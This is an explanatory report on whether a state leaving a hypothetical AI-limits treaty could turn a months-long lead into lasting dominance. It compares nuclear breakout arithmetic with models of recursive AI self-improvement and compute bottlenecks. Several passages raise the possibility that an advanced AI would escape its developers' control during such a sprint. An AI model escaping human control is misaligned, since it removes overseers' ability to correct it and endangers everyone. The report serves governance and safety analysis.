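# Could a Short AI Lead After Leaving a Treaty Be Decisive?

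## What would leaving an AI treaty involve, and what counts as a decisive lead?

A limits agreement is an international agreement that caps or pauses the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted some, chiefly because they fear that AI far beyond human ability would escape human control. Anyone drafting one has to consider that a party may later decide to leave. The question is whether a state that left, and then trained AI without limits for some months while its rivals were still holding back, could gain lasting dominance over them. The first few atomic bombs did not give the United States such dominance, but AI may differ from bombs in important ways. Since nobody has ever left a treaty of this sort, the evidence has to come from models, measured trends in AI, the draft texts and the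 history of arms control.

In one hypothetical case, the United States and China have spent three years under a treaty that caps the training of AI models. Inspectors work in both countries' large data centres, where the chips run older models for hospitals, banks and software firms. One government then gives notice that it is leaving, sends the inspectors home, takes the chips off their permitted work and begins a training run a hundred times larger than the cap allowed. It does not have to build anything first, because the data centres, the power lines and most of the engineers are already there.

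### Why the drafts cap computing power

Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, algorithms and skilled staff. The chips perform an enormous number of small calculations that gradually adjust the model, and the algorithms determine how much ability the developer gets from each calculation. Chips are the easiest of these for an outsider to count, because they are expensive and specialised, few factories can make them, and a frontier developer needs thousands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its draft agreement on this fact. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft caps the calculations used in training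 rather than the model's ability, and sets the cap low, because nobody can say in advance how large a training run would produce dangerous abilities.

The draft limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, they use. It prohibits any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10^22 are unrestricted. Further training of an existing model has a lower cap of 10^23. Without it, each side could keep improving the models it had before the agreement. The main cap is below the amount some developers were already using in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

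How quickly a state could pass the legal limit of 10^24 operations depends heavily on how many chips it has. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At the draft's figure of 990 trillion operations a second for each chip, 16 H100s would need two years of uninterrupted work at full speed to reach the limit. The state in the example, with 100,000 H100s running at half speed, would reach it in under six hours and 10^26 in a little over three weeks.

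A state that passes the treaty's limit does not immediately have the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. The time it needs to reach that capability after it stops complying is called *breakout time*, a term familiar from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Nobody knows how long this would be for superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues do not claim to. They concede that it may be too short if the chips survive, and that scrapping the chips and the supply chain behind them might extend it to a decade or more. They would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

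A cap on computing power alone would also become less effective as algorithms improved. The draft relies on an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, after four years of unrestricted research, a training run at the cap would match one that had needed about eighty times as much computing at the start. So the draft also bans much research on AI methods. Scher and colleagues think states could enforce this ban because so few people can do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide.

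### What a departing state would have to do

Inspections catch secret cheating but do not stop a government that breaks the limits openly. In that case, the MIRI draft relies on sanctions and, if those fail, on other ways of disrupting the work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a separate text that covers withdrawal in detail. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty text has the same thresholds as the MIRI draft and sets up an International Superintelligence Agency to police them.

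Its withdrawal clause, *Article XV*, lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help the agency certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after leaving. This requires every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with advanced chip-making equipment, to be moved to a place abroad that the agency approves or made permanently inoperable.

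A state that leaves the treaty can also still be targeted under it. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, on credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies the parties must first try sanctions and similar pressure. The parties promise one another not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression. A state that has left is not bound by that promise, so it could respond to a strike on its data centres as it would to any other attack.

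The withdrawal clause rules out the scenario at the top of this section. A government that obeyed it would leave the treaty with no large clusters, so it could not race ahead, and its rivals would have had a year's warning. A head start therefore requires either a breach, in which the state keeps its chips or skips the notice, or a treaty with softer terms. Softer terms seem fairly likely, since it is hard to picture the United States or China ratifying a clause that requires it to surrender its AI industry in order to leave. Governments do leave treaties of unlimited duration. The United States, for example, left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance.

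*Treaty exit* is a state's open departure from an agreement limiting AI development, with or without the notice the agreement requires. *Breakout* is any advance past the agreed limits, whether open or secret. A state can cheat for years without leaving the treaty, or leave without training anything. The case considered here is a state that does both, leaving openly and then starting a *sprint*, which is all-out development with no limits.

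### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, no agreement caps anyone's training, and the talks under way are much less ambitious. In September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. The Chinese version uses just "AI", as shown in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which prints the two versions side by side. Both versions also include a channel for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought this might lead to a notification system but did not expect talks on comprehensive governance.

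Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two leaders wanted humans involved in every major military decision and insisted that American laboratories keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.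 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a safety "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* reports that few people know what form it would take.

### Months ahead, or abilities ahead

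A *head start* is a lead in calendar time. A *capability gap* is a lead in what the two sides' AI systems can do at the same moment. People often confuse the two, and most of the dispute is about how large a capability gap a given head start produces. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, a state six months ahead has about 1.4 times as much of it as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same head start gives the state 64 times as much.

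Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate is based on the pace of progress in 2025, so it leaves open how wide a gap six months would create during a sprint. Leaving a treaty also differs from ordinary competition because the other parties barely advance for as long as they keep obeying the cap.

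### What would make a lead decisive

The term *decisive strategic advantage* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A participant in an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gave its definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The group then argued about whether the early American atomic monopoly had qualified. The same participant thought that it might have, if the United States had struck Soviet cities with its first bombs and quickly made more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would more likely have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. These are guesses about a war that never happened, but they show that the definition doesn't specify how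 long the domination has to last or how much damage the winner may take in achieving it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, use a more demanding definition from forthcoming work by Coates. A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. A country that could wreck its rival's economy but could not stop its rival's missiles would not qualify. It would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which Patell and Guest note would require many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough. Because the question is about lasting dominance, this report uses "decisive" in this stricter sense from here on,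 to mean that one actor can impose its will on all others and keep that position.

A decisive lead is easily confused with one that is only useful or frightening. A lead is *useful* if it lets a state do something worthwhile sooner, such as fixing flaws in its power grid's software before attackers find them. It is *frightening* if rivals think it threatens their survival, and it can frighten them even while their own nuclear forces still work. Leaders may also *believe* a lead is decisive when it is not. "But whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The remark is evidence of how a president talks about the race, but not of what winning would bring.

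Patell and Guest worry that a government that expects the United States to gain a decisive advantage might go to war to prevent it, even if such an advantage is technically impossible. They also think a rival may react more calmly if it doubts that such an advantage can exist, that the United States is close to one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. A rival that expects to catch up later also has less reason to take that risk.

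### The argument in five premises

The case that a short lead after treaty exit would be decisive needs all of the following.

1. Capability rises fast after exit. If it creeps upward, some months of freedom buy a somewhat better version of what everyone already has.
2. The lead holds. The others do not copy, steal or rediscover the leaver's methods quickly enough to close the gap.
3. The lead becomes usable power. Cleverer software has to turn into weapons, production or influence while the gap is still open.
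4. The others cannot answer in time, whether by restarting their own programmes, by sabotage or force, or by the threat of nuclear retaliation.
5. The leaving state keeps control of its AI.

If any one of them is false, the conclusion fails, but that is not always reassuring. If only the fifth is false, the result is the catastrophe that the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues expect something like this. They allow that superintelligence that reliably served its maker might bring unrivalled economic, military or technological power, but they do not think developers are on course to build it that way. They therefore think a sprint would endanger everyone without giving anyone dominance.

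All five premises must hold at once, which is a demanding requirement. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time. At 50 per cent each, they would all hold about 3 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrations, and adding more steps to the list can make the risk seem too small, because the premises depend on one another. For example, very rapid progress would widen the gap, leave rivals less time to copy or respond, and perhaps help the leader turn its lead into power faster, though it might also make control harder.

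The argument therefore depends on speed more than its single place on the list suggests. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took part in the 2014 reading group, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid changes, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Leaving a treaty openly removes part of the surprise, since everyone knows that the sprint has begun, but it may be much harder for outsiders to tell how fast it is going.

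## Why might months matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons?

If arms-control negotiators can't make cheating impossible, they can try to make it slow, so that other governments have time to react. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this explicitly, and much of the arithmetic behind it is public. The deal shows how breakout time works and why the method is hard to carry over to AI.

### How the Iran deal arrived at one year

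Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent U-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion, but a weapon normally needs uranium with about 90 per cent. Gas centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Breakout time meant the time Iran would need to make enough of this material for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), American intelligence expected building the bomb to take about a year as well, but assumed that Iran could do both at once.

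*The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) estimates that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months. The American negotiators were instructed to raise it to a year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to a former US nuclear official in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They bargained mainly over the number and type of centrifuges, the amount of enriched uranium in stock, and how far it was enriched, and they could offset a concession on one with a gain on another. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and 12,000 kg of enriched uranium, some of it at nearly 20 per cent. The deal let it run 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest design and keep 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent.

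Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimates that a bomb's worth of material takes about 4,000 units if the work starts from natural uranium. Iran's old centrifuges had averaged 0.79 units a year each, so the calculation is short:

5,060 centrifuges × 0.79 units a year ≈ 4,000 units a year

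That makes enough material for one bomb in 12 months. Starting from low-enriched uranium, the same machines would need only 2.9 months, but they would need about 1,050 kg of it, and the deal allowed 300 kg. The time also depends on how much material a bomb needs. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen, 2015) assumes a larger amount, which requires 5,000 units of enrichment work, or about 15 months for these centrifuges starting from natural uranium.

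The limit on enrichment level mattered because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. In an example from the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 170 units of enrichment work when starting from natural uranium, but fewer than 18 when starting from uranium already at 19.75 per cent. A country that enriches only to 20 per cent, for peaceful reasons, has therefore already done about nine-tenths of the work.

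A stock of partly enriched uranium therefore shortens the job but does not make the centrifuges faster. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that Iran would have needed 13 times the enrichment capacity to break out 13 times faster, in four weeks instead of a year. Output can even slow during a sprint. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that 6,104 centrifuges, using the low-enriched stock, could make enough weapon-grade uranium for the first bomb in 2.3 months, but would need at least three and a half years to make enough for five. Once the stock is gone, each further bomb takes about ten months.

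The one-year figure covered only the facilities Iran had declared, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. During the talks, FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argued that Washington was not demanding inspections tough enough to rule out hidden centrifuges.

Iran's nuclear knowledge proved harder to reverse than its equipment. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year. By March 2022, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at as little as one week. The Congressional Research Service reports that returning to the old limits would no longer have restored the full one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research on AI methods to avoid the same problem.

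### What the first bombs did for their owners

A state that breaks out of a nuclear agreement gets a few bombs, which history suggests are not enough for dominance. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The U.S. Department of Energy (1993) released a count of the U.S. stockpile in those years. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* and CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* give higher numbers, and the latter also has figures for the Soviet Union.

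| Year | US weapons (U.S. Department of Energy) | US weapons (Gartner) | Soviet weapons (CNDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | none |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | none |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | none |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | none |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. Afterwards the American nuclear monopoly achieved surprisingly little. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It kept installing communist governments in Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain, but an airlift of food and coal kept the city going. Above all, the monopoly did not stop Stalin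 from building his own bomb. It may have made him more cautious in Europe, but that is hard to prove either way.

American production accelerated from 4 new weapons in 1947 to 123 in 1949 because factories and designs improved, since finished bombs don't help make more. The American lead in numbers kept growing long after the monopoly ended. In 1962 the United States had 25,540 warheads, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), and the Soviet Union had roughly 3,300, according to CNDP. Even so, Kennedy had to bargain with Khrushchev to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

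The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a country can be alone with a powerful weapon for four years without becoming dominant. But the United States never seriously tried to use its monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union, so this is weaker evidence that it could not have become dominant.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It did so in January 2003 and tested its first device in October 2006, three years and nine months later. American intelligence estimated the yield at less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, and four months after the test North Korea agreed to shut down its main reactor in return for fuel oil. The bomb gave North Korea something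 to bargain with and probably some protection, though its artillery already threatened Seoul. It did not give North Korea control over South Korea or any other country.

North Korea was poor and came late to nuclear weapons, so hardly anyone would have expected it to dominate. The American case is closer to that of a leading power that leaves an AI treaty and gets ahead of everyone.

### When starting first is enough to win

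The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of deterrence theory, pointed out in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962) that if every country gave up its weapons, people would still know how to make them, so a crisis could set off a race to rearm. The stability of a disarmed world would depend on whether a head start could win that race. If a country that began a few weeks early could stop the others from catching up, each government would have a reason to start at the first rumour of rearmament. Governments would have little reason to hurry if late starters could still arm themselves well enough to make an attack ruinous.

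A limits agreement would leave the world in a similar position, since the data centres and engineers would remain and everyone would know that the work could restart. Suppose American satellites detect a sudden rise in power use at a Chinese data centre. It could be a banned training run, or a large hospital system running its ordinary models. If the United States can catch up after falling some months behind, it can ask for an inspection and wait for the result. If it can't, waiting looks reckless, and restarting its own training at once may be safer. China would see that restart and face the same decision.

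A state's *response window* is the time it has to respond effectively to a rival's breakout. A government's beliefs about the length of this window could matter as much as its actual length, because a government that thinks it has two weeks will act on that belief even if it has two years.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a related problem makes an agreement hard to reach in the first place. Some nuclear treaties rested on rough equality and on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. An AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may give the sides no such reason for restraint, and a leader that expects to gain that monopoly has little reason to let inspectors warn its rival. Daley adds that if inspectors discover a banned training run after the model has been trained and copied, they are too late to give any warning.

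### How far behind the second country usually is

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists when different countries first had technologies such as the atomic bomb and the satellite. Katja Grace summarizes the gap between the leading project and the next as a few months to a few years. The Soviet atomic bomb came 49 months after the American one, and the first American satellite came four months after Sputnik.

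Bostrom was interested in how these gaps compare with *takeoff speed*, how fast AI would go from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. If that took three weeks, even a project with only a four-month lead would finish before the second project started. If it took ten years, a project four years behind would be well into its own takeoff when the leader finished. The cases in between are harder to judge because, when progress is accelerating, a second project can already be taking off and still be far behind when the first one finishes.

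If AI projects are as far apart as past rivals were, one could go through takeoff alone only if the whole takeoff lasted a few months, or at most a few years. After a treaty exit, the gap could be smaller than it was between most of those rivals. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry, whereas a state still obeying an AI treaty might already have chips and trained staff, and would lose mainly the time its leaders took to decide.

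In the same reading group, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A state with a quarter of the world's output would need only to triple its output to match everyone else combined. Dominance is therefore more plausible for a great power leaving a treaty than for a single company pulling ahead, though tripling output within months would still be extraordinary.

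### Models that help to build models

The main reason to expect AI to differ from nuclear weapons is that a trained model can help make the next one, whereas a finished bomb does not help enrich uranium for another. A model can write code, run experiments and produce training data.

If two states each make one bomb every ten months and the second starts ten months after the first, the leader will have two bombs when its rival has one, and ten when its rival has nine. The lead stays at one bomb, but it matters less as the arsenals grow.

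Now suppose that AI ability, on some measure, takes six months to double the first time, three months the second and six weeks the third, because each model speeds up work on its successor. A state that starts six months early will have eight times its original ability after ten and a half months, while its rival will not yet have doubled. These numbers are invented, and whether AI research would accelerate like this depends partly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. But the example shows how a lead of a few months could be very important in one kind of race even if it would be trivial in another.

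Chips and centrifuges are both reusable, but a centrifuge can only enrich more uranium, while the chips that trained a model can run many copies of it the next day, and some of those copies can do research. Copying a model also takes almost no resources, whereas each bomb uses up its own uranium.

### A pause defined by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026 would apply the Iran deal's method to AI. It would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to develop a dangerous one, rather than freeze AI at today's level or set a fixed cap on computing power. Dangerous models include those that can improve themselves without human help and those that can enable an attack with biological weapons.

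The author actually wants one year, to give slow institutions time to respond, and admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. The rest is a safety margin, because the author thinks any estimate of the time left could be badly wrong. AI helps with its own development, so the author expects the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI to go faster than the fifth before it. Having one year instead of an estimated three would be tolerable, but having four months instead of an estimated year might not be.

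As in the Iran deal, negotiators could trade one limit against another, for example by permitting a more capable model but allowing each developer fewer chips. The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a much more efficient training method, the treaty's authority could order everyone to destroy the most capable permitted models and go back a generation.

The proposal contrasts AI with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does not speed up work on the other half. That is true of the amount of material but misleading about enrichment, because the last stage before weapons grade is by far the shortest. The Iran deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent partly for this reason, and much the same argument supports stopping AI well short of the danger point.

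The target would be very hard to meet. The author believes that full self-improvement is one or two years away at the current pace, so a freeze at today's level would be too late. The proposal therefore calls for destroying at least the leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. But nobody can recall models that the public has already downloaded, and the author estimates that the best of these are only six to eight months behind the leaders. Going back to them would bring breakout time to 18 to 32 months, by the author's figures. The remaining time would have to come from deep cuts in chips, and nobody has measured how much time a given cut would add.

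### Where the comparison breaks down

Iran's negotiators and their critics disagreed about centrifuge efficiency and hidden sites, but they agreed that breakout time meant the time needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines that amount as containing 25 kg of U-235. Estimating Iran's breakout time was therefore mostly a matter of dividing the enrichment needed by the enrichment rate. AI has no comparable endpoint, so estimating an AI breakout time requires forecasting research progress.

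This uncertainty would affect both sides after a treaty exit. The state that left would not know how long it had to keep going before its lead was worth the sanctions and the risk of attack. Its rivals would not know when it had become too late to respond, so they might act early, or keep delaying because no clear line had been crossed.

Nuclear weapons can also deter in small numbers, an effect that AI may lack. One weapon is probably too few. The Arms Control Association argues that a single untested weapon is not an effective deterrent, and that Iran would be unlikely to risk sanctions and possible military action to get one. But a handful of working weapons can deter a far stronger country, because losing even a few cities would outweigh almost anything that country might gain. A nuclear latecomer can therefore be reasonably safe without matching the leader's arsenal.

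A slightly better AI model does not give its owner such a threat. If it finds 10 per cent more flaws in an enemy's software, the enemy has more to repair but can use its own models to help. If progress is gradual, a short lead in AI could be worth less than a short lead in bombs. If progress is fast enough to open a very wide gap, the follower is in a worse position than the Soviet Union was in 1949, because there may be no modest level of AI at which it can stop and feel safe. It would have to rely on other protection, chiefly its existing nuclear weapons.

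## How fast could AI improve once a state lifts its limits?

A state that leaves a limits agreement can train larger models on the chips it already has. It can also use those models for AI research, and if they find better algorithms, the same chips will produce better models. The gains from larger training runs end once every chip is in use, but better algorithms could keep helping for much longer, and progress might speed up as the models doing the research improved. Most of the disagreement about what a state could achieve in a few months concerns the algorithms.

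### What larger training runs would add

The research institute Epoch AI combines 37 tests of AI ability into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch's data to estimate how this score rises with the computing used to train a model, and the estimate works out to about 4.5 points per doubling.

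The state in the opening example began a training run a hundred times larger than the treaty allowed. On that trend, the new model would score about 30 points higher than one trained at the cap. For comparison, 16 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from its later Claude Opus 4.8. But the trend may not hold over such a wide range, and the developer would also need enough good training data.

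The real gain could be much smaller, because the MIRI draft lets people keep using models they trained before the treaty. If the state's best permitted model had already taken 10^26 operations to train, a new run of the same size would gain nothing from its scale. To improve on that model, the state would need a larger run or better algorithms.

### How AI research could feed itself

In this debate, "software" means the methods that turn computing power into AI ability. A new method that reaches the same ability with half the computing power counts as a doubling of software.

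Suppose a state has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of a model that does AI research as well as a human expert. The copies find a method that halves the computing each one needs. The state can now run 20,000 copies on the same chips, or use the saving to train a more capable model. Either way, it has a stronger research workforce to look for the next improvement. If this feedback keeps speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that this kind of feedback could turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

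Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, however, so each further doubling of software takes more work. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing research effort. Economists put the two forces into one equation:

growth rate of software = k × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of software)^β

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well people can do research in parallel. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure *r* from history by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort during a period of steady progress.

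Once AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, research effort grows as fast as the software improves. If r is above 1, the extra effort from each doubling of the software more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The table gives the length of each doubling in months, assuming the first takes one month and there is no penalty for parallel work.

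| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 4.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 2.44 | 3.28 | 4.42 | 14.3 |

Six doublings make software 64 times as efficient. At an r of 1.2, the doublings shorten quickly enough that, in theory, an infinite number would fit into about nine months. Real progress would reach some limit before then. With a penalty for parallel work (λ = 0.5) and r still at 1.2, the six doublings would take slightly longer, 5.2 months.

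The result in this example depends heavily on the first doubling taking one month. At the threefold yearly improvement that both the MIRI draft and Cunningham and colleagues assume, software doubles only once every seven and a half months. The table therefore assumes that automating research has already made progress seven or eight times faster. An r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but it can start slowly. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of seven and a half months, all six doublings would take nearly three years.

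Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines r differently from the table in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In that paper, r is the power to which software is raised in the equation for its own growth. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point, but an r of 1.2 in the table corresponds to about 1.17 in Forethought's notation.

### How high r might be

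In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which an AI system learns by trial and error). Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. They also consider the data poor, because nobody has good measures of how much research was done or how much the software improved.

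For language models, r can fall at the borderline of 1 or well above it, depending on which estimate of recent progress is used. If software and research effort both triple each year, r is 1. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that software improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted, not just the initial training. If research effort still triples, that would put r at about 2.1. The correct figure may be lower, since research effort has probably grown faster too.

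Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models only what happens after AI can do all AI research. They assume that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They guess there is about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years' progress in less than one year at about 20 per cent. Both percentages come from a simulation whose inputs are largely educated guesses.

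Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that an explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company. They expect growth that also depends on AI-built chips and factories to spread across many countries and industries. A state with a short head start would therefore gain most from software progress, which needs the fewest outside suppliers.

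### The time each round takes

An AI system has to find an improvement, test it and put it into use before that improvement can help find the next one. Forethought calls the length of this loop the generation time and shows that it limits how explosive progress can be. If the generation time stays constant, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot approach infinity within a finite period. That would require the generation time to shrink towards zero.

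In a sprint, this limit could matter well before anything approached infinity. Suppose each round includes a new training run and takes two months. A six-month head start contains three rounds, so software would have to improve fourfold in each one to end up 64 times better. At an r of 1.2, the sixth doubling in the table takes only 17 days, which is too short for such a round. But some improvements, such as a faster way of running an existing model, need no new training and can go into service the same day.

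While the rounds were speeding up, the capability gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind would keep widening. The speedup would stop widening the gap once the rounds could not get any shorter or more productive.

### Would experiments run short of chips?

AI researchers, human or artificial, need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If a state adds a million AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments, most of the researchers may have to wait for computing time.

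Whether a shortage of chips would stop an explosion depends on how far research labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, a developer can make up for the shortage with more labour, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much labour the developer adds.

Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, implying an elasticity of 2.58. This suggests that labour and computing can readily replace each other, so an explosion would be possible if r were above 1.

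But models also grew much larger over those years, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted how many experiments a company could afford on models close in size to its best ones. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require each proportional improvement in software to make the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

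The data cannot show which version is right. For lack of anything better, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed much, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, whose 2026 paper calls their results inconclusive.

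People who doubt the bottleneck argue that better researchers need fewer experiments. They might spot a bad idea before testing it, or learn to predict a large model's behaviour from a small one. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gave the same answer, a developer could run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-size experiment uses. This would speed up progress only if AI became better at such predictions than human researchers are, because the past rate of progress already reflects their skill.

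Even a bottleneck might leave room for a large gain. Suppose that labour and computing each contribute half of the research effort at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort. With an elasticity of 0.8, it could raise research effort up to 16-fold. If software had been tripling every year, doubling the effort would let it triple in six months, and a 16-fold increase would let it triple in a little over three weeks, at least until ideas got harder to find. Computing is a bottleneck in both cases, but only the 16-fold increase could give a state a huge lead within a few months.

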